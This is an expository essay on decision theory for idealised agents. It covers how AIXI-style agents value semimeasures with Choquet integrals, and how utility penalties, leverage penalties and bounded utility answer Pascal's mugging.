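In imprecise probability, a credal set is a closed, convex set of probability measures. As *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains, a set with one member gives ordinary expected utility, while the set of all measures represents complete ignorance. The credal set for a semimeasure usually lies between these extremes. In the earlier example with four programs, the first bit was 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 was missing. The corresponding credal set contains every measure that gives 0 a probability between 1/2 and 3/4.

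To evaluate a utility function u with a semimeasure ν, Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. When the empty history has a probability of one, the formula is

∮ u dν = ∫_0^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db + ∫_{−∞}^0 [ν(u ≥ b) − 1] db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b. The second integral is zero if utility is never negative. For an ordinary probability measure, the formula gives the usual expected utility.

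Suppose that utility is 8 if the first bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1. For b up to 4, the utility is at least b whichever bit comes, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1. For b between 4 and 8, only a 0 is good enough, so it is 1/2. Above 8, it is 0. The integral is therefore

4 · 1 + 4 · 1/2 = 6.

We get the same result by giving the whole missing quarter to the worse outcome, since 1/2 · 8 + 1/2 · 4 = 6. In general, the Choquet integral of a bounded utility function equals the lowest expected utility of any measure in the credal set. An agent that maximises this integral chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also ranks choices by their lowest expectation, but its models can add a constant to the expectation.

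The death reading gives an expected utility of 1/2 · 8 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/4 · 0 = 5. Any completion would give more, because both bits have utilities above 0. Normalising the probabilities would give 6⅔.

Subtracting 10 from both utilities gives −2 and −6. The first integral is then 0. In the second, b between −2 and 0 contributes −2, and b between −6 and −2 contributes −1/2 · 4 = −2, for a total of −4, which is 10 less than before. Under the death reading, the value falls only from 5 to −2.5. If the agent could instead have a certain outcome with a utility of 7, which becomes −3 after the subtraction, it would prefer that outcome on both scales under the ignorance reading. Under the death reading, it would prefer the certain outcome on the first scale but the gamble on the second.

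So the Choquet integral doesn't depend on the zero point, but it does depend on which outcomes count as possible. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a break in the predictions is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the risky policy worth more than 2/3. Its value is

Σ_t 2^-t · (2 · 2^-t + 1 · (1 − 2^-t)) = 4/3,

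and the agent now prefers it. The table compares four ways of treating the missing probability. The safe policy is worth 1 under all of them.

| Treatment of missing probability | Value of the risky policy |
|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end (Hutter's original definition) | 0 |
| Death, with a reward of 0 from then on | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible reward from then on | 4/3 |
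| Normalisation, which removes the risk | 2 |

If the list of possible rewards also included 0, the value under the ignorance reading would be 2/3, even if the environment never gave that reward. If the list included −10, the value would be −6. A reward that no hypothesis predicts can therefore change the agent's choice.

### Utilities for histories that end

Both readings fit into a single framework. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure ν with a total probability of one corresponds to exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite histories together. P assigns each finite history x the probability that ν loses there, which is ν(x) minus the combined probability of the one-step extensions of x. The probability that ν assigns to a set of infinite histories is P's probability of the set plus P's probability of each finite history whose infinite continuations all lie in the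 set. In the four-program example, program B prints a 0 and stops. It counts towards "the first bit is 0" but not towards "the first two bits are 00", because its output could have continued with a 1.

For a non-negative utility function, the Choquet integral equals the ordinary expected utility under P when each finite history is assigned the utility of its worst continuation. The ignorance reading is therefore one way of assigning utilities to histories that end. The death reading is more general because it also allows other assignments, such as a high utility for a life that ends well, and not all of these correspond to a Choquet integral.

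The two readings agree if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them 0, because the worst continuation of any history is then an endless run of zeros. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value function in this case.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens in cycle t. Without discounting, waiting one more cycle is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing. To exclude such cases, they require utility to be continuous, which means that for any infinite history and any ε > 0, some finite beginning of the history determines the utility to within ε, however the history continues. The example violates this because an agent that has waited a million cycles may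 still end up with almost 1 or with 0. They show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

Continuity also keeps utility bounded in this framework, given finitely many actions and percepts. Suppose u were unbounded. There are only finitely many possible first cycles, so u must be unbounded over the histories that begin with some particular one. For the same reason, u must be unbounded over those of these histories that share some particular second cycle. Repeating this step gives an infinite history such that u is unbounded over the continuations of every finite beginning. But by continuity, u stays within ε of a single number over all continuations of some finite beginning, which is a contradiction.

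The divergence that de Blanc proved for unbounded utility therefore never arises in this framework. In his example, utility is the number of 1s before the first 0. This function isn't continuous, since an endless run of 1s has utility 0 while any finite run of 1s can be continued to give arbitrarily high utility. Neither reading would make its expected utility finite, because the infinite histories alone give an infinite sum.

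### What an algorithm can approximate

The Choquet integral is lower semicomputable if the probabilities of histories are lower semicomputable and the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for the value of a single policy and for the highest value that any policy can achieve. Under the death reading, expected utility is also lower semicomputable for discounted rewards if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, because the two readings then agree. It may not be when rewards are negative.

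For example, suppose an environment runs program n on input k and returns nothing until it halts. If it halts, the first reward is −1 and all later ones are 0. The only possible rewards are −1 and 0, and the discount factor is again 2^-t. Under the death reading, the value is −1/2 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm must start at 0 and lower its estimate if the program halts, so it approximates the value from above. Under the ignorance reading, the value is −1/2 if the program halts and −1 if it doesn't, because the worst completion has a reward of −1 in every cycle. The estimate starts at −1 and can only rise. (The utility is negative here, but adding 1 to it would raise the Choquet integral by 1.) If rewards can be positive or negative, estimates under the death reading may move both ways, which makes the value limit computable.

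Wyeth and Hutter point out that this advantage has limited practical importance. The earlier construction of a policy within ε of the best value needs only limit computability. Updating on evidence can also destroy lower semicomputability, as it does for M. However, a policy that maximises the Choquet integral at the start remains optimal later, except after histories with probability zero, so the agent could commit to it without recalculating. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

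### Whether a silent program means the end of the world

The death reading is open to Sterkenburg's objection that the binary sequence itself should be able to represent the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal requirement for the class of hypotheses to contain a universal element.

The "dead" percept seems to do what he asks, but adding it to ξ gives an environment outside AIXI's class of hypotheses. With the new percept, the probabilities sum to exactly one, so they can be lower semicomputable only if they are computable, and ξ is not computable. To print "dead" at the right moment, an algorithm would have to recognise that a program will never print anything again.

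I think this makes the objection stronger.

If an algorithm can detect a death, such as a fall from a cliff, an ordinary hypothesis can represent it by printing "dead" from then on. The missing probability then comes from programs that get stuck, and getting stuck has no obvious connection to dying. For example, a hypothesis program could return five percepts and then search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before returning the sixth. If the conjecture is true, the program never returns the sixth percept, and under the death reading this counts as a prediction that the agent dies after the fifth.

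The supposed chance of death also depends on the choice of universal machine. For example, one universal machine gets stuck if its program begins with 1, and otherwise imitates T on the rest of the program. Using this machine halves M's probability for every string of one or more bits, so the chance of death before the first percept is at least 1/2. The agent can correct other machine-dependent probabilities by observation, but it can't test an action that it believes would kill it.

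Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading. The ignorance reading avoids treating Goldbach's conjecture as a threat, but an agent that doesn't know what will happen has no obvious reason to assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede this and suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might be better. In the post, Wyeth calls the paper one line of evidence that might make pessimism under ignorance seem natural.

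The computability results provide little support for pessimism, because optimism does about as well. In the example with program n, the value under the best completion would be 0 if the program never halted and −1/2 if it did. An algorithm could approximate this value from above, which is no harder than approximating the pessimistic value from below.

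## What a utility penalty does to an agent's beliefs

A prior that is well defined and keeps an agent's expected utility finite is also a state of belief, which the agent may still be wrong to hold. For simplicity, let the hypotheses again be outcomes x, and let u be computable and unbounded, with positive integer values.

An agent with positive utilities and a finite expected utility E penalises utility whether or not anyone designed it to. For every x, P(x) · u(x) is one term in a sum of positive terms that equals E, so P(x) can't be more than E / u(x). In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky similarly concludes from his own refusal to pay the mugger that his expected utilities can converge only if he gives the promise to save 3↑↑↑3 lives a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less.

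### The conflict with universality

A prior that is at most a constant over utility cannot dominate the universal distribution m. The product m(x)u(x) is unbounded, because the outcomes x_n constructed earlier have short descriptions and utilities of at least n². But if a prior P satisfied both P(x) ≥ c · m(x) and P(x) ≤ C / u(x) for positive constants c and C, then m(x)u(x) would be at most C/c, a contradiction.

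An agent can still use the penalised distribution m(x)/u(x). It is lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can approximate m(x) from below and divide each approximation by u(x). Its values sum to less than one, and the expected utility before normalisation is

Σ (m(x)/u(x)) · u(x) = Σ m(x) = Ω.

It doesn't dominate m, because m(x) is u(x) times as large and u has no upper limit.

However, m(x)/u(x) does dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ with a finite expected utility. Let S be a whole number at least as large as that expected utility. Then μ(x)u(x)/S is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so for some positive c,

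m(x) ≥ c · μ(x)u(x)/S, and therefore m(x)/u(x) ≥ (c/S) · μ(x).

The prior m(x)/u(x) dominates only hypotheses under which expected utility is finite, because if m(x)/u(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for all x, the expected utility under μ is at most Ω/c. The penalty therefore removes exactly those hypotheses under which the agent's expected utility would be infinite, and no lower semicomputable prior with finite expected utility can exceed m(x)/u(x) by more than a constant factor.

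The St. Petersburg game is one of the hypotheses that the penalised distribution cannot match to within a constant factor. The game pays 2^n with probability 2^-n, while the penalised distribution gives that prize a probability of 2^-n · m(n). The shortfall in bits, log₂(1/m(n)), grows without limit, but slowly. For the prize at the thousandth toss, it is at most about 17 bits plus a constant.

Dominance is a lenient standard, though, because it ignores constant factors. The penalised distribution dominates the hypothesis that a particular outcome is certain, because that hypothesis has a finite expected utility. But if the outcome has utility 2^100, the constant is smaller by a factor of 2^100 than it would be under m.

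### How much evidence the penalty requires

An observation provides one bit of evidence for a hypothesis if it is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. In general, a likelihood ratio of L multiplies the odds by L and provides log L bits. For an improbable hypothesis, dividing the prior probability by u divides the odds by about u, so the agent needs about log u additional bits to raise the odds to what they would have been without the penalty.

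| Utility promised | Bits needed to cancel the penalty |
|---|---|
| 2^100 | 100 |
| 10^80 | About 266 |
| A googolplex, or 10^(10^100) | About 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | More than a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

Any bits needed because the hypothesis is complicated come on top of these.

A hundred bits of evidence can be easy to get. In an example from Xu, hearing a stranger introduce himself as Mark Xu raises the odds that this is his name from one in a million to about 20 to 1, which takes about 24 bits. Watching a hundred coin tosses gives 100 bits of evidence for the sequence that came up.

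No one could receive enough evidence to overcome the penalty on the other numbers used in Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky imagines a brain that takes in a million bits of data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. He puts the highest possible likelihood ratio at 10^(10^26), "at the absurdly most", but his assumptions give only about 10^(4 × 10^16), or some 10^17 bits of evidence. Overcoming the penalty on a googolplex requires 10^83 times as many bits.

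Even 100 bits of evidence are much harder to get for a promise than for coin tosses. The likelihood ratio can't exceed one over the probability of seeing the same thing if the promise is false. Suppose a mugger opens a hole in the sky, and the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing this in a dream or a psychosis if the promise is false. The hole then provides at most 30 bits. Staring at it for another hour adds little, because someone who was dreaming would probably keep seeing it.

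### An agent that nothing could convince

In Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle," a mugger claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a simulation, and offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent refuses because it thinks the probability that he will do so is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. The agent now accepts that he is a Matrix Lord, but is still certain that he won't save a googolplex lives.

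A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support about a googolplex people, and we could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves. This case is a stronger objection to the penalty than the first, because it involves no promise and nobody with a reason to lie.

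An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't avoid the problem by promising to keep an open mind. For any hypothesis H and possible evidence e,

P(H) ≥ P(e) · P(H given e).

If evidence e would raise the probability of hypothesis H to at least 1/2, then H has a prior probability of at least P(e)/2 and contributes at least P(e) · u/2 to expected utility, where u is the utility promised under H. To keep expected utility below a fixed limit, the agent must therefore consider the convincing evidence about as improbable as the promise. It can't reasonably do this for a hole in the sky, because the probability of hallucinating such a hole is far greater than one in a googolplex.

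One reply is that the agent can act on evidence that hardly changes its beliefs. If H has a prior probability of w/u and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, H contributes about

(w/u) · L · u = w · L

to expected utility, as long as its probability remains small. In Yudkowsky's example, the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion to one, so handing over five dollars has an expected value of a billion lives. The agent pays, and would react in the same way if the mugger had offered 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky thinks this less stupid than ignoring the hole, but is uneasy about an agent that pays while giving the promise a probability of about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The calculation also leaves out w. If the story takes 100 bits to specify, a billion lives shrink to about 10^-21 of a life, and the agent keeps its money.

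Yudkowsky would rather revise the prior. A well-calibrated agent should almost never see evidence of 10^10 to 1 for a hypothesis it gave a probability of 10^-100. If it does, it should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether its original estimate was wrong. He compares this to mathematics, where someone might give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see a lemma that seems to imply it and give the theorem and lemma together 90%. This breaks the rules of probability, but it's reasonable for someone who can't work out every consequence of the axioms in advance.

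The mugger replies that, by the inequality above, if evidence would change Yudkowsky's mind, the promise must already be probable enough to act on. Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent and insists that the mugger produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. This seems right as advice to a person, but it doesn't specify when a formal agent should abandon the prior. Yudkowsky calls this part "formally a tad underspecified".

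*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* proposes changing the decision procedure instead of the probabilities. Muggers carry guns because people pay muggers who have them. Similarly, an agent that pays for large claims encourages more of them, so it should refuse at first. Once the mugger has opened the sky, the agent should pay, because nobody would go to that much trouble to cheat someone out of five dollars. A commenter objected that the harm from encouraging ordinary liars is tiny compared with even a very small chance of saving a googolplex lives. The author answers partly that agents in other worlds face the same decision, and partly that the probability really is that low before the mugger appears, which reintroduces the penalty.

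### Grounds for a penalty

The linear prior in Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a promised reward of n a probability of c/n, for some constant c. If paying costs one unit, the agent accepts every offer when c is more than 1 and rejects every offer when c is less than 1. Gwern claims that this agent's losses are limited because each broken promise lowers c until the agent stops paying.

Bayes' rule doesn't support this if c is an unknown rate that applies to all offers. Suppose the agent thinks c is either 1.1 or 0.9 and leans towards 1.1. A broken promise of a million units has a probability of 0.9999989 in the first case and 0.9999991 in the second, so it is almost no evidence either way. If the mugger doubles the promise each time, even the evidence from an endless series of broken promises adds up to a negligible amount, and the agent never stops paying.

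Gwern also suggests that a number's complexity might equal its size. 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in our mathematical language but a very long one in other languages, and the average length over all languages might be 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. But a prior averages probabilities rather than lengths. If a number takes 10 bits to describe in one language and a million in another, and both languages have equal weight, the average length is about 500,000 bits, but the average of 2^-length is still about 2^-11. And if the complexity of n were n, the probability of n would be about 2^-n, far below the linear prior's c/n.

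Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that we should adjust high estimates of an action's value towards a prior based on what actions usually achieve. A commenter on his essay proposed giving a mugger's promise of utility u a probability of 1/u². This works for a single promise, which contributes only 1/u to expected utility. But if the possible promises are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, they contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum is infinite.

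The same discussion covered a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of an action's value follows a bell curve. Its expected value is finite, but it penalizes large values much more harshly. If the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value above 2^100 has a probability of about 2^-3473, so the agent needs some 3,500 bits of evidence instead of 100. A smooth curve also doesn't give round numbers extra probability, although a prize of exactly $1,000,000 is more likely than one of $743,328.

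These proposals start from the conviction that paying the mugger must be wrong. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts this openly and argues that the most promising way to justify refusing is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show why this approach can look arbitrary. Their Pascal gives x days of bliss a probability of 1/(10^6 · (x + 1,000)). The mugger then reveals that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same, and the expected utility diverges. Pascal replaces x with 2^x in the formula, and the mugger asks what reason Pascal has for the change besides wanting to keep his wallet.

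A penalty on total utility would have covered the colleagues from the start, because it applies to everything the hypothesis yields. But the penalty still has no independent justification. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky raised the same doubt about penalising computation: "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" Hiller and Hasan prefer to leave the probabilities unchanged and balance the mugger's offer against equally large rewards that might come from refusing. This works only if the two sides balance almost exactly.

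Hanson's leverage penalty is more plausible. It depends on how many people you could affect, and he justifies it by arguing that few people are in a position to affect many others. Suppose there are N people, and each one's fate depends mainly on at most 100 others. Then there are at most 100N pairs in which one person decides the other's fate. Anyone who decides the fate of X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can do this. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

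Unlike a utility penalty, this one doesn't apply to a vast, happy population that nobody in our position can affect. It also doesn't require extreme modesty, because evidence can overcome a low prior. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that humanity would have to put its chance of affecting global warming at one in billions or less, given how many future people are at stake, but that figure is only the prior. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and that about 10^11 humans have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of the humans who determine that future is then about 10^-68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks looking around the room provides enough evidence, since so few of those lives would include that experience.

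The counting argument fails if each person's fate can depend on any number of other people. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a Matrix Lord who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, he offers a few people the chance to spare one person in each of the next googolplex simulations a speck of dust in the eye. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, which isn't rare enough to offset a googolplex specks. An infinite population causes a similar problem, because everyone in it could affect any given number of people.

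The penalty also covers only beings who could have been in the agent's position. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* notes that a hypothesis could contain vast numbers of beings who matter morally but can't act. Counting people would not protect an agent that wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky suggests counting every element in a causal network instead of every person, and combining this with a complexity penalty. He describes a multiverse in which these probabilities would be the true frequencies. Each program has a share of reality that depends on its complexity, and divides that share among the elements of its world. He claims only that the two penalties are consistent, not that this multiverse exists.

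### Beliefs that depend on desires

With a 1/u penalty, two people with the same evidence can have different beliefs because they want different things. Suppose Ann cares about the number of happy lives, while Ben cares only about his own comfort. Both consider the hypothesis that a distant civilisation contains 2^100 happy people. Without a penalty, each would give it odds of 1 to 2^10. The penalty lowers Ann's odds to about 1 to 2^110 and leaves Ben's unchanged. Both then see the same 40 bits of evidence for it. Ben now considers the civilisation almost certain, at 2^30 to 1, while Ann's odds are still 2^70 to 1 against it.

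An agent's beliefs can also change without evidence. Suppose two equally simple hypotheses, A and B, yield utilities of 1 and 3, so their penalised probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The agent buys a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if A is true. Its tastes then change so that both hypotheses yield a utility of 1, and each now has a probability of 1/2. The agent sells the ticket for $55, losing $15 even though it has learned nothing about A or B.

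The choice of universal machine makes m partly arbitrary too, but it changes m by at most a constant factor, while the factor between Ann's prior and Ben's has no upper limit across hypotheses. That factor is fixed for any one hypothesis, so enough evidence would bring them to agree about the civilisation, but they would never agree about a googolplex.

A better defence is that the agent can make the same choices without the strange beliefs. Take the fixed prior with weights 2^-n / v_n, where v_n is the largest utility that program n yields for any of the first n actions. Since

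(2^-n / v_n) · u(φ_n(k)) = 2^-n · (u(φ_n(k)) / v_n),

we can move the penalty from the probability to the utility. Evidence multiplies both sides by the same likelihood, so the choices still match after any observation. Ann could then believe in the distant civilisation, and the physicist in the dark energy equations, while giving less weight to what happens if they are right. The objection therefore applies to the penalty as a theory of belief, but not to the choices it recommends. Treated as a theory of value, though, it has the odd consequence that one life counts for less in a world where more lives are at stake.

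### Bounded utility

An agent that accepts limits on what it values can bound its utility directly. It can then keep m or any other prior, and its beliefs depend only on evidence.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent might one day reach its bound, find every action equally worthless and starve. This applies to a utility function that stops rising, but not to one that approaches its bound without reaching it. For example, if there are N happy lives, utility could be

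N / (N + 10^11).

More lives are then always better. Gwern's other worry, that nobody knows where to put the bound, is harder to answer. A bound that is too high leaves the agent open to mugging, and one that is too low makes the agent stop caring too early.

With this formula, 10^14 lives have a utility of about 0.9990 and 10^15 lives about 0.9999. An agent responsible for 10^15 people would rather let nine tenths of them die than accept a 0.1% risk of losing them all, because that risk would reduce expected utility to about 0.9989.

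An agent with the fixed penalised prior would make the opposite choice. Suppose its utility is the number of lives, or 1 if there are none, and these two actions are the only ones. The most lives it could achieve is 10^15 if the catastrophe would not happen and 10^14 if it would. Dividing the probability of each case by its maximum raises the agent's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. The agent still takes the risk, because the expected number of survivors is about 9.9 × 10^14 if it does and 10^14 if it doesn't.

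But the penalty can distort even a known probability. Suppose an agent can keep 10^15 people safe or gamble on a fair ten-sided die, which saves 10^17 people if it lands on ten and no one otherwise. An agent with no penalty or bound would gamble, because the expected value is 10^16 lives. The bounded agent refuses because it values 10^17 lives hardly more than 10^15. The penalised agent refuses too, but only because it believes the die has about a 0.1% chance of landing on ten.
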